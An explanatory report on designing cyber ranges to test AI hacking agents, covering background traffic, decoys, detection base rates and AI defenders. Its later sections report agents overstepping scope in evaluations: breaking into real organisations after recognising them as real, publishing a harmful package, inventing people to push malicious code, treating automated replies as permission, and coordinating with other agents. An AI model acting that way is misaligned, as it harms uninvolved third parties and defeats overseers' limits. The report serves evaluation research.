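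Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the whole chain, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Both did better in a later round of tests, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covers. AISI also tested two models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

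| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 of 32 steps on average (AISI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average (AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 2 of 10 | — (Digital Watch) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later test | May | 6 of 10 | — (Help Net Security) |
| GPT-5.5, later test | May | 3 of 10 | — (Help Net Security) |
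| GLM-5.2 | Summer | — | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier (AISI) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Summer | — | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier (AISI) |

With ten runs per test, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 3 and 6 successes.

In April, AISI described the range as an easier target than many real networks because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but that its success against well-defended ones was uncertain. The shortage of ordinary machines probably also makes the range easier, since a network that fits 32 steps into about 20 hosts has few places for an agent to get lost.

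The results contain indirect evidence about background. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. If the token limit is what stops the agent, background that wastes a third of its tokens should make it complete fewer steps. How many fewer would depend on where in the chain the agent was when it ran out.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI says such a stall may mean that the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or that it can't sustain a long plan. Background would mainly make the long plan harder to sustain. A model that fails at step 12 because it can't reverse-engineer a program will fail there on an empty network too, so the tester would learn nothing new about it by adding a thousand hosts.

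Cooling Tower, another of AISI's ranges, shows how misleading a total can be. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security.

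### A hardened range with little clutter

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to know whether a model could find an attack path by itself in a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts.

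The company's network has three separate directories of Windows accounts and machines, one each for its offices, IT management and research. The agent starts without a login and has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.

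Zero Energy is still a small network with no real users and none of the old systems that pile up in a real company, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It tests whether an agent can get through strong controls more than whether it can find three important machines among a thousand. The agents did face technical false leads, because they formed theories about the services, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools. An agent that can discard a wrong theory about a protocol may also be good at discarding a useless server, but Zero Energy doesn't test this.

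A misconfigured router also made the task easier. It let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer hosts. AISI plans to fix this and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Even a small range that specialists have reviewed can contain an unplanned way in, and a larger one may contain more.

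Judging by the cost of these runs, an evaluator probably could not exhaust a strong model's budget just by filling a range with dull text. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. If the furniture company's 20,000 emails average 200 tokens each and its 4,000 documents average 1,000, the agent could read everything once for 8 million tokens. At the median run's average price per token, that would cost about $18. Repeated reading would cost more, and the agent might still misunderstand what it read.

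Clutter on a real network may even help the attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agency also advises companies to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. An old server gives an agent one more machine to examine, but it may also have a vulnerability that the company has fixed everywhere else, and the advice suggests that the agency worries more about the vulnerability.

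### Larger test networks and a live one

Two studies from 2025 tested agents on networks with more machines than The Last Ones. *Incalmo* presents a system that lets a language model direct an attack without writing every command. For example, the model can choose a host to move to, and the system then looks up a known weakness on that host and exploits it. The model's main task is then to decide where to go next, which is the part of the job that background ought to affect most.

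To test the system, the researchers built MHBench, a set of 40 networks, many of them small company networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The goal is to copy important files in 10 of the networks and to gain full control of important hosts in the other 30. The researchers designed 10 of the layouts by hand. Some follow shapes from earlier research, such as a star or a chain, and others follow public reports of real attacks.

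The shape of a network can matter more than the number of hosts. Suppose 25 hosts form a chain, and each can be reached only from the one before. If the files the agent is after are on the last host, all 25 are on the attack path and none is background. If the 25 hosts form a star instead, the agent might reach the other 24 directly from the central one. If only one of those holds the files, the other 23 are background. Comparing these two networks would show little about the effect of size, because the agent has to break into 25 hosts in the chain but only two in the star.

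As published, *Incalmo*'s networks differ in layout and goal as well as size, so a difference between two scores could come from any of these. The networks could still be a good starting point for an experiment, because the researchers set them up with code. A tester could take one network, add 200 ordinary laptops to the script and change nothing else.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) uses a much more realistic setting. It compares AI agents with human professionals on a live university network, where the users, old servers and mistakes were all real. The researchers built an agent program, ARTEMIS, and found that it performed well against the human participants at a fraction of the cost.

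This is good evidence that an AI agent can do useful work amid real background. But the participants were doing a penetration test, a search for weaknesses that the owner can then fix. Such a search can succeed in many places, so the size of the network may have helped ARTEMIS. The same network might have been much harder for an agent that had to reach one particular student database.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. Participants had access for four days and worked for up to 10 hours, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. There were too few participants for a reliable statistical comparison. The researchers suggest building copies of such environments that others can run again. JYVSECTEC already does similar work when it models an organisation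 in RGCE.

Comparing scores from these separate networks can't isolate the effect of background. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs in May, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 in December. These results don't show that stronger security makes a network easier to attack, because the models, goals, starting positions and routes to the goal also differed. Similarly, if an agent did worse in RGCE than on The Last Ones, the cause might be the extra hosts, a harder password or a slower link.

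### Decoys as deliberate false leads

Research on decoys, a form of background designed to mislead, comes closer to an answer because it often compares similar networks with and without them. A honeypot is a fake system that exists only to attract attackers. A honeytoken is a fake piece of data, such as a password that opens nothing. Neither has a legitimate use, so anyone who touches one is suspect.

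According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), attackers tend to assume that a decoy is genuine, even when they see evidence against it, because most things on a real network are genuine. A small test range may weaken this assumption. If almost every machine is either a target or a decoy, an agent that has met one decoy has good reason to suspect the next machine. Adding ordinary hosts could make the decoys more convincing, so the combined effect of decoys and other background may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

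The Tularosa study tested decoys on human attackers. Professional hackers spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes four groups: one faced decoys, one was only told that there might be deception, one had both the decoys and the warning, and a control group had neither. Both the decoys and the warning affected how well the attackers progressed towards the real targets. Those who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

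Because the copies were identical apart from the decoys, this design separates the effect of the decoys from the difficulty of the attack path. It also shows that the attacker's beliefs matter. *Honeyquest* (2024) summarises the same line of research as finding that decoys work even when attackers know about or suspect them. A tester of an AI agent should therefore treat the instructions as part of the experiment, since an agent told that the range is full of traps could get different results on the same network from one told nothing.

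A decoy's appearance also matters. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) reports an experiment in which people attacked real machines and honeypots. The researchers left both with their default features in one version, disguised only the honeypots in another, and disguised both in a third. Attackers tried more exploits on the honeypots and copied more data from them when the honeypots were disguised. Disguising the real machines too made no difference. This gives range builders a reason to check what the extra hosts look like to a scanner before paying for more of them.

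Human results may not apply to a language model. An agent can keep examining servers at the same pace all night, whereas a tired person might stop after the third useless one. The agent's training text may also have included a lot about honeypots. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can notice signs of deception and move on, whereas a fixed attack script may continue with a fake host after selecting it. The agent can still use a large share of its actions before it moves on. In the earlier example, if two honeypots each took up 100 of the 300 actions, only 100 would remain for everything else. That would be enough for an agent with perfect clues, but an agent that had to check 12 hosts would run out.

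Several newer studies have tried decoys on AI agents. *AgentTrap* (2026) tests eight agents on a web application with one real, exploitable entry point and one fake one that changes its answers in response to the agent's behaviour. The researchers compare this trap with a fixed decoy, a decoy that follows a set sequence, and no defence at all. The undefended test is essential because the researchers can't learn much about the trap from an agent that often misses the real hole even without a decoy.

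*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a particularly strong result for another system, AgentSnare, which leaves clues that lead the agent to a fake host run by a language model. On 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a benchmark based on known security holes, the agents did not exploit the real hole in any of three attempts per task. The decoys' contribution to this result depends on how many of the tasks the agents could solve without them. The same paper cites evidence that suitable prompts can make agents good at spotting honeypots, so a result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold with another.

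*Optional Traps* (2026) addresses a problem in many of these experiments. Suppose the furniture company replaces the database password in its settings file with a fake one that raises an alarm. The agent tries it and fails. The fake password may have misled the agent, but removing the real one would have stopped this attack anyway. The study therefore compares a system that has only had its weakness removed with one that also has decoys. The decoys are ordinary fake assets and a fake login. They contain no hidden instructions to the model, so they resemble the useless passwords and servers of a real network more closely than many other traps for AI agents do.

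To measure the effect of adding background to a range, the builder has to keep everything else the same. If the builder adds 200 laptops and also changes the firewall so that they can connect, the firewall change may explain the agent's new result.

Tularosa and the controlled tests with AI agents come closest of these experiments to varying background alone, but they vary decoys designed to attract attackers or waste their time. An ordinary laptop, old invoice or forgotten mailbox usually has no such purpose and may contain something useful to an attacker. Decoy studies therefore probably overstate how much an ordinary host would slow an agent down, and they can't measure how often it would help the agent.

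Adding ordinary hosts will most likely make runs longer and more expensive for a strong model with good search tools. Failures will probably become common only if the tester sets a tight limit or the false leads are very convincing. This prediction is based on the costs of the Zero Energy runs and the arithmetic of search, and a test could easily prove it wrong. If the extra hosts contain real passwords, the agent may well finish sooner.

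## Does background change whether an AI agent is detected?

Ordinary traffic matters mainly when somebody is trying to find the agent, because it can hide the attack. Otherwise, it does little to hinder the attacker beyond slowing the network slightly.

A Swedish experiment comes close to showing this directly. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker on a network of 37 virtual machines in Crate, a cyber range owned by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Some runs had simulated employees who exchanged emails, opened files and used internal web pages, while others had no users. Each run lasted two hours, about as long as the attacker needed to reach its goals unopposed.

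The researchers also varied the defender, which could shut a machine down or disconnect it from the network. They rated each machine's importance and applied a penalty for as long as the attacker controlled it or the defender kept it out of use. The table gives the average penalties when the attacker took the fastest route to its target.

| Defender | Attack cost, no users | Attack cost, users | Defence cost, no users | Defence cost, users |
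|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 931 | 1,479 | 3,790 | 8,046 |
| Trained program | 816 | 1,435 | 5,491 | 11,770 |
| Program trained with some false alerts | 1,673 | 1,655 | 1,541 | 4,157 |
| Three human operators | — | 2,141 | — | 815 |

Without a defender, the users changed the cost of the attack by less than 1 per cent. With an automated defender, they at least doubled the cost of the defence, because the defender shut down or isolated machines after false alerts. The attacker also did more damage against two of the three defenders when users were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts.

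The human operators caused much less disruption than the programs, but their total cost was still slightly higher than that of doing nothing, because this attacker took over few valuable machines. Against a version of the attacker that explored more widely, two other operators had an average total cost of 2,875, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing.

Each automated defender was tested in only seven or eight runs per combination of attacker and users, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The attacker was also a conventional program that chose from a fixed set of actions. A language model might find something useful in the employees' emails, in which case the users would affect the attack even without a defender.

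### What a defender sees

A defender works mainly with three kinds of record. A network flow summarises one connection, including which machines communicated, when, for how long and how much data they exchanged. Logs record what happened on a machine, such as logins, page requests and programs that started. An alert is a message from a detection program that has matched an event to a rule or found it unusual. In the Swedish range, software on almost every machine sent events to a central database, which applied 586 published rules as well as the database product's own.

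An agent can stand out in all three. One of the furniture company's laptops normally contacts the mail server, a file server and a printer. If it contacts every machine in the office within two minutes, the flows show a scan. Hundreds of failed logins in a row suggest that a program is guessing passwords. Commands that arrive every few seconds from midnight to morning probably don't come from an employee.

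Thoroughness may be another sign of an AI agent. Three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) agreed that what an attacker produces is the most reliable way to tell an autonomous AI from a person misusing one. One expected a person to do the minimum needed, such as disguising a single function in a program, while an AI might disguise the whole program. These are opinions, and nobody has yet tested them on a range full of ordinary users.

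Legitimate software can also be fast and repetitive. A backup program may contact every machine each night, and an administrator's script may log in to forty laptops in a minute. The simulated staff in the Swedish range therefore included an administrator who sometimes ran commands on machines remotely. On a range with no administrator, a defender could treat every remote command as an attack and always be right.

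Background also has to appear in the same records as the attack to make it harder to detect. The 100,000 page views make the agent's search for the upload form harder to spot in the web server's log. They add nothing to the office network's records, so if the agent later moves from the web server to a laptop, that connection may be the only one of its kind all day. To test whether defenders would notice this step, a tester needs simulated administrators and office staff more than additional shoppers.

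Even a large exercise can have little traffic. Cyber Yankee, a US National Guard exercise, gives each of its four blue teams about 200 virtual machines, most of them workstations with simulated users. In *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas*, Cashman, Milner and colleagues (2025) report that a network sensor there captured about 20 megabytes an hour. That is about 44 kilobits per second, within the range that McHugh considered too low for the simulated air force base. If an agent tried 1,000 ports (numbered entry points) on each of 200 machines with 60-byte packets, the scan would add 12 megabytes. The sensor probably missed some traffic, because network faults limited what it could collect.

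### Eighteen true alarms among a thousand

The furniture company's false alarms, described with RGCE's attack detectors, are an example of a general problem. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) worked out what it means for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

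The share of alarms that are true depends on both error rates and on the mix of events:

True share = (attack events × detection rate) ÷ (attack events × detection rate + harmless events × false alarm rate)

The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform on two days with the same 20 attack events. The detector catches 90 per cent of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. An analyst is assumed to need five minutes to check an alarm.

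| | Busy network | Quiet range |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.8 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Time to check every alarm | 85 hours | 95 minutes |

If the alarms arrive in random order, the analyst on the quiet range will probably find the attack with the first one. On the busy network, the first true alarm will on average be the 54th, after about four and a half hours of checking. The detection rate and the agent's actions are the same on both networks.

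Axelsson used similar figures for a small office with a few tens of workstations: a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to limit false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be true, and Axelsson thought that nobody would keep responding to the alarms. The office and its attack rate were assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever harmless events greatly outnumber attacks.

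A detection rate from a quiet range may therefore be accurate and still give a false impression of how well people would respond. If a tester reports that the defenders found the agent in six minutes, readers also need to know how many false alarms those defenders faced.

False alerts are rarer without users, but they still occur. When neither an attacker nor a defender was active in the Swedish range, every alert was false. At each check, the average chance of a false alert for any given attack step was 1.7 per cent without users and 3.3 per cent with them. With a check every 30 seconds for two hours, that comes to about four false alerts per step without users and eight with them. The machines' own routine activity presumably set off the alerts that occurred without users.

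The calculation understates how well an analyst can find the attacker by looking for patterns. If all 18 true alarms concern one address and the 1,000 false ones are spread over 500 others, the analyst can rank the addresses by number of alarms and find the attacker at the top. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond, since acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

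The agent may also cause far more than 20 attack events. If it causes 5,000 of the day's million events, the same detector produces 4,500 true alarms and about 995 false ones, so 82 per cent of the alarms are true. Background should therefore matter most when an attack leaves few traces, and much less when an agent scans the whole network and guesses thousands of passwords.

### What to count as detection

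*Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study in which one AI model attacks and another defends, measures the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection event, which can be an alert, a log entry or a response by the defender. These may come close together on a quiet network, but on a busy one a log entry may sit unread for days. A tester who counts that entry as detection would report that the attack was detected even though no defender had noticed it.

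It is safer to record several scores separately:

| Score | When to record it | Likely effect of more background |
|---|---|---|
| First true alert | The detection program flags something the agent did | Small for a fixed rule; possibly large for a program that learns what is normal |
| Recognition | A defender concludes that an attack is under way | Later, because of false alarms |
| Containment | The agent has lost access to every machine it held | Later, because the defender must distinguish it from real users |
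| Disruption | Throughout the run, for every user or service the defender blocks by mistake | Hard to measure at all without users |

The tester also needs to know what the agent had achieved by each of these times. If it copies the customer records after 50 minutes and the defender recognises the attack after 60, the detection is correct but too late to protect the records.

Some testers may prefer an alert penalty, which takes points away or ends the run when the agent sets off an alert. This is cheap and easy to repeat because it needs no defender. But ending the run at the first alert assumes a defender who always recognises a true alarm and responds at once. The analyst with 1,018 alarms to check can't do that, so the rule may make the agent look less dangerous than it would be on a busy network.

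### AI attackers against working defences

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 cover several kinds of defence, including filters that only block requests and AI defenders that can change the whole network.

*PACEbench* (2025) put websites with simple, known weaknesses behind web application firewalls, which inspect requests and reject those that look like attacks. No model solved any of these challenges. The firewalls could reject requests but could not investigate the agent or remove it from the network. The result is weak evidence about current agents, because models have improved greatly since then and GPT-6.2 Astra got past Zero Energy's automated protection in all 12 of its runs.

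In another study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents competed in contests where each side attacked the other's systems and repaired its own. Defending agents repaired weaknesses in 54.3 per cent of cases, while attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3 per cent. The defenders' advantage disappeared when the researchers took operational constraints into account. These contests show how well agents fix weaknesses, but a defender can do that without noticing the attacker.

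Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues made the fullest comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). They ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on four networks, first alone and then against an AI defender that could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules and isolate machines. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. On the first two networks, the attacker's goal was to find flags, pieces of text planted to prove that it had got in. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines it fully controlled.

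| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | None | None |
| Larger company, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | None | None |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6 h 53 min | None in 4 h 39 min |

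In the first two rows, the defenders had access to every machine. When a single defender protected only one machine, the attacker still found 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the larger one.

Much of this effect came from blocking traffic, not from detecting the attacker. On the two company networks, the defenders set the machines' firewalls to reject all traffic by default before the attacker could establish itself. On the larger network, this made every server unreachable. At the furniture company, the same measure would have closed the shop, and the first sign would have come from the simulated customers. The researchers scored these runs by flags, so the defender wasn't penalized for making the servers useless, whereas Nyberg's team would have penalized it for every machine.

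The comparison in the last row is also less clear because the runs differed in length. The lone attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, whereas the defended runs ended after less than seven. In one undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, the attacker compromised only three machines. When alias2-mini defended this network, it put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections. Even without a defender, the attacker might therefore have compromised few machines in seven hours.

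Detection did play a part when Opus 4.6 was defending. The defender identified the attack 32 minutes after it began, by which time the monitoring system had recorded 4,157 alerts. The defender blocked the attacker's address and had contained the attack 16 minutes later.

At the technology company, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours, yet the attacker took nearly twice as many machines from alias2-mini. Both models left the monitoring system's default passwords in place, and alias2-mini later locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 replaced the passwords of the company's user accounts, but the attacker then found one of the new passwords in the monitoring system's records.

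The defenders also had the advantage of knowing the whole network and, on the last two networks, starting 30 minutes before the attacker. Each defended result in the table's last two rows comes from a single run. The logs are good evidence of what happened in each run, but the results are a poor guide to how often it would happen again. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and CYBER RANGES, which supplies ranges for military and government exercises, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders. The study compared networks with and without a defender, so it can't show whether more users would have hidden the attacker.

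AI agents have also operated under real monitoring systems. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reported a two-week exercise in which agents looked for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's cloud platform, which had the same detection systems as the version its researchers use. One basic commercial product flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to use credentials. One agent found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150, which AISI has since closed.

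The test covered detection but not response, because AISI wanted the agents to keep looking for weaknesses. The copy also had no real users or data. Unexpected traffic might have been harder for the advanced product to detect on the busy version, where researchers start new programs and move files all day.

Later that month, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during an evaluation. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before anyone noticed.

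Human defenders could investigate and evict an AI attacker much as KYHA's blue teams do with human ones. Published work covers some parts of this. In Cyber Yankee, human teams defended networks with simulated users, but the AI being tested was the network sensor. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that researchers have also explored using language models to help the defenders in NATO's Locked Shields exercise. ARTEMIS ran on a university network of 8,000 machines with real IT staff, but they let its suspicious actions through, so that study can't show how far it would have got if they had tried to stop it.

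### How much an undefended result can support

AISI warns against reading too much into its early results. It said it planned to follow them with tests on ranges with active monitoring, protection on each machine and real-time incident response. The list of AISI's posts up to late October 2026 included no results from such a range. Zero Energy, which followed in December, still had nobody to respond to alarms.

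AI developers include similar limits in their system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview limits its finding to networks with no active defences and minimal monitoring, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 3*. According to *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital written with AI help, Claude Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and its card includes AISI's judgement that it was capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it had access.

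Such results may overstate the danger to a company that watches its network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while the AI defenders at the technology company noticed their attacker within about two hours. The models and networks were different, but a defender who needs two hours to notice an intruder could have more than 13 hours left to stop it. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an undated assessment by the AI testing company Irregular, also says that models struggle in open-ended or noisy environments. Newer models have probably made parts of the assessment out of date, since it also says that models fall short of fully autonomous intrusions.

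But many real networks are not well watched. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. That same month, according to onyxdigital, an OpenAI agent spent two and a half days inside the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. All four were working organisations, so their networks presumably had real users and ordinary traffic. These cases show that poorly watched networks with realistic backgrounds exist, but not how common they are, because an agent that fails to get in, or that a defender removes within minutes, is less likely to make the news.

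Supporters of undefended tests also argue that these tests measure the most an agent can do. This helps a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, since an agent that can't complete an attack when nobody resists will usually do no better against a defender. But an agent might exceed its test result with a larger token budget, or on a real network, which may contain leftover passwords that the range lacks. A defender can also help the attacker by accident, as Opus 4.6 did when it left its new password where the attacker could read it.

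An AI agent's successful attack in a test without defenders is good evidence of the danger to unmonitored networks with similar weaknesses. For a company with a working security team, it shows only that the team may have to stop the agent. To estimate how often the team would succeed, a test needs defenders who can respond and enough ordinary activity to cause false alarms.

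## Third-party systems, isolation and staying in scope

An agent that copies the furniture company's customer records undetected may still have gone out of scope, for instance by getting in through the payment provider. The tester can discover this only if the range includes a payment provider. In a closed internet with many other organisations, the tester can watch an agent go far out of scope without any real organisation being harmed.

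A tester would want a payment provider with a weak password in the range even if it made the records easier to reach, because this use of background has little to do with difficulty. Such tests became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents attacked real organisations during several evaluations.

### Tests that reached real organisations

The breaches Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which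 a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

In four of those runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and got into a database of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

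Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

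Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by a single agent, so they are a poor guide to how often this would happen. OpenAI says that the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Even so, a human tester hired to attack one network would hardly need a written rule against deceiving strangers. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going out of scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage this behaviour, but some agents did the same when they had the correct instructions.

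### What agents do when they can stray safely

In September, AISI reported the same kind of behaviour in a simulation that tested for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. The filters were off again, but the agents had no internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts.

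These conditions probably raised the rate. An agent that reads about a series of failures has a reason to try something unusual. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, and it sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. In RGCE, a member of the white team could answer such a request with a plain no and see whether the agent obeyed. But ambiguous permission can't easily explain all the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

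The simulated people also affect the results. In the simulation a reviewer approved the harmful code, but in July a real maintainer refused it. A range with gullible reviewers will produce more completed attacks than one with strict reviewers, even if the agents try equally often. The tester should therefore count attempts separately from completions. Attempts are the better measure of whether an agent stays in scope.

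OpenAI's tests rank the two models the other way round. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without applying the same restraint to other people's software. OpenAI penalised cheating during training, and it warns that a zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks. Another possible explanation is that Sol tries supply-chain attacks as often as Astra but lacks the skill to finish them. AISI's finding that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activities counts against this. Whatever the reason, a populated range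 can contain many kinds of trap and so test for more kinds of trespass than a range with only one.

AISI has also published a broader count of runs in which agents attempted to cheat, meaning that, to complete the task, they tried to go out of scope or do something the instructions expressly forbid. In its cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These rates can't be compared directly with the September figures because the definition may cover minor violations as well as attacks on outsiders.

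### Live internet, no internet or an emulated one

A tester can connect the agent to the real internet, cut it off completely, or give it a closed imitation such as RGCE's.

| Arrangement | What the tester can observe | What can go wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | How the agent uses real services and treats real strangers | It harms people who never agreed to the test | Little to build, but constant monitoring and perhaps a long clean-up |
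| No internet | Whether it attacks the test equipment or tries to break out | The tester mistakes a lack of opportunity for restraint | Little; staff load the tools beforehand |
| Emulated internet | Which outside organisations it attacks, and how | A missing service cuts an attack short, or the agent recognises the simulation | Months of building, or the fee for an existing range |

The live internet is the most realistic arrangement, but it makes runs hard to repeat. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so those runs were not independent. Restoring AISI's own machines would not have removed the material from someone else's website, whereas staff running a closed range can reset the website too.

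AISI also had no live monitoring of the evaluation. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. It is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access.

One compromise is to let the agent download tools from a short list of real sites. The filter must then block uploads, because the registry where Mythos 5 published its package is also an ordinary place to download software.

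In a test with no internet, the agent has no outsiders to harm, so the test shows little about how it would treat them. According to Mathur, AISI ran Zero Energy this way, which was sensible for testing whether the agents could break into one company. But if an agent attacks no third party in such a test, that isn't evidence of good behaviour.

An emulated internet can test how an agent treats third-party systems, but it takes a lot of work to build. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, and that range models only one company. RGCE already includes many organisations, so a customer would not have to start from scratch.

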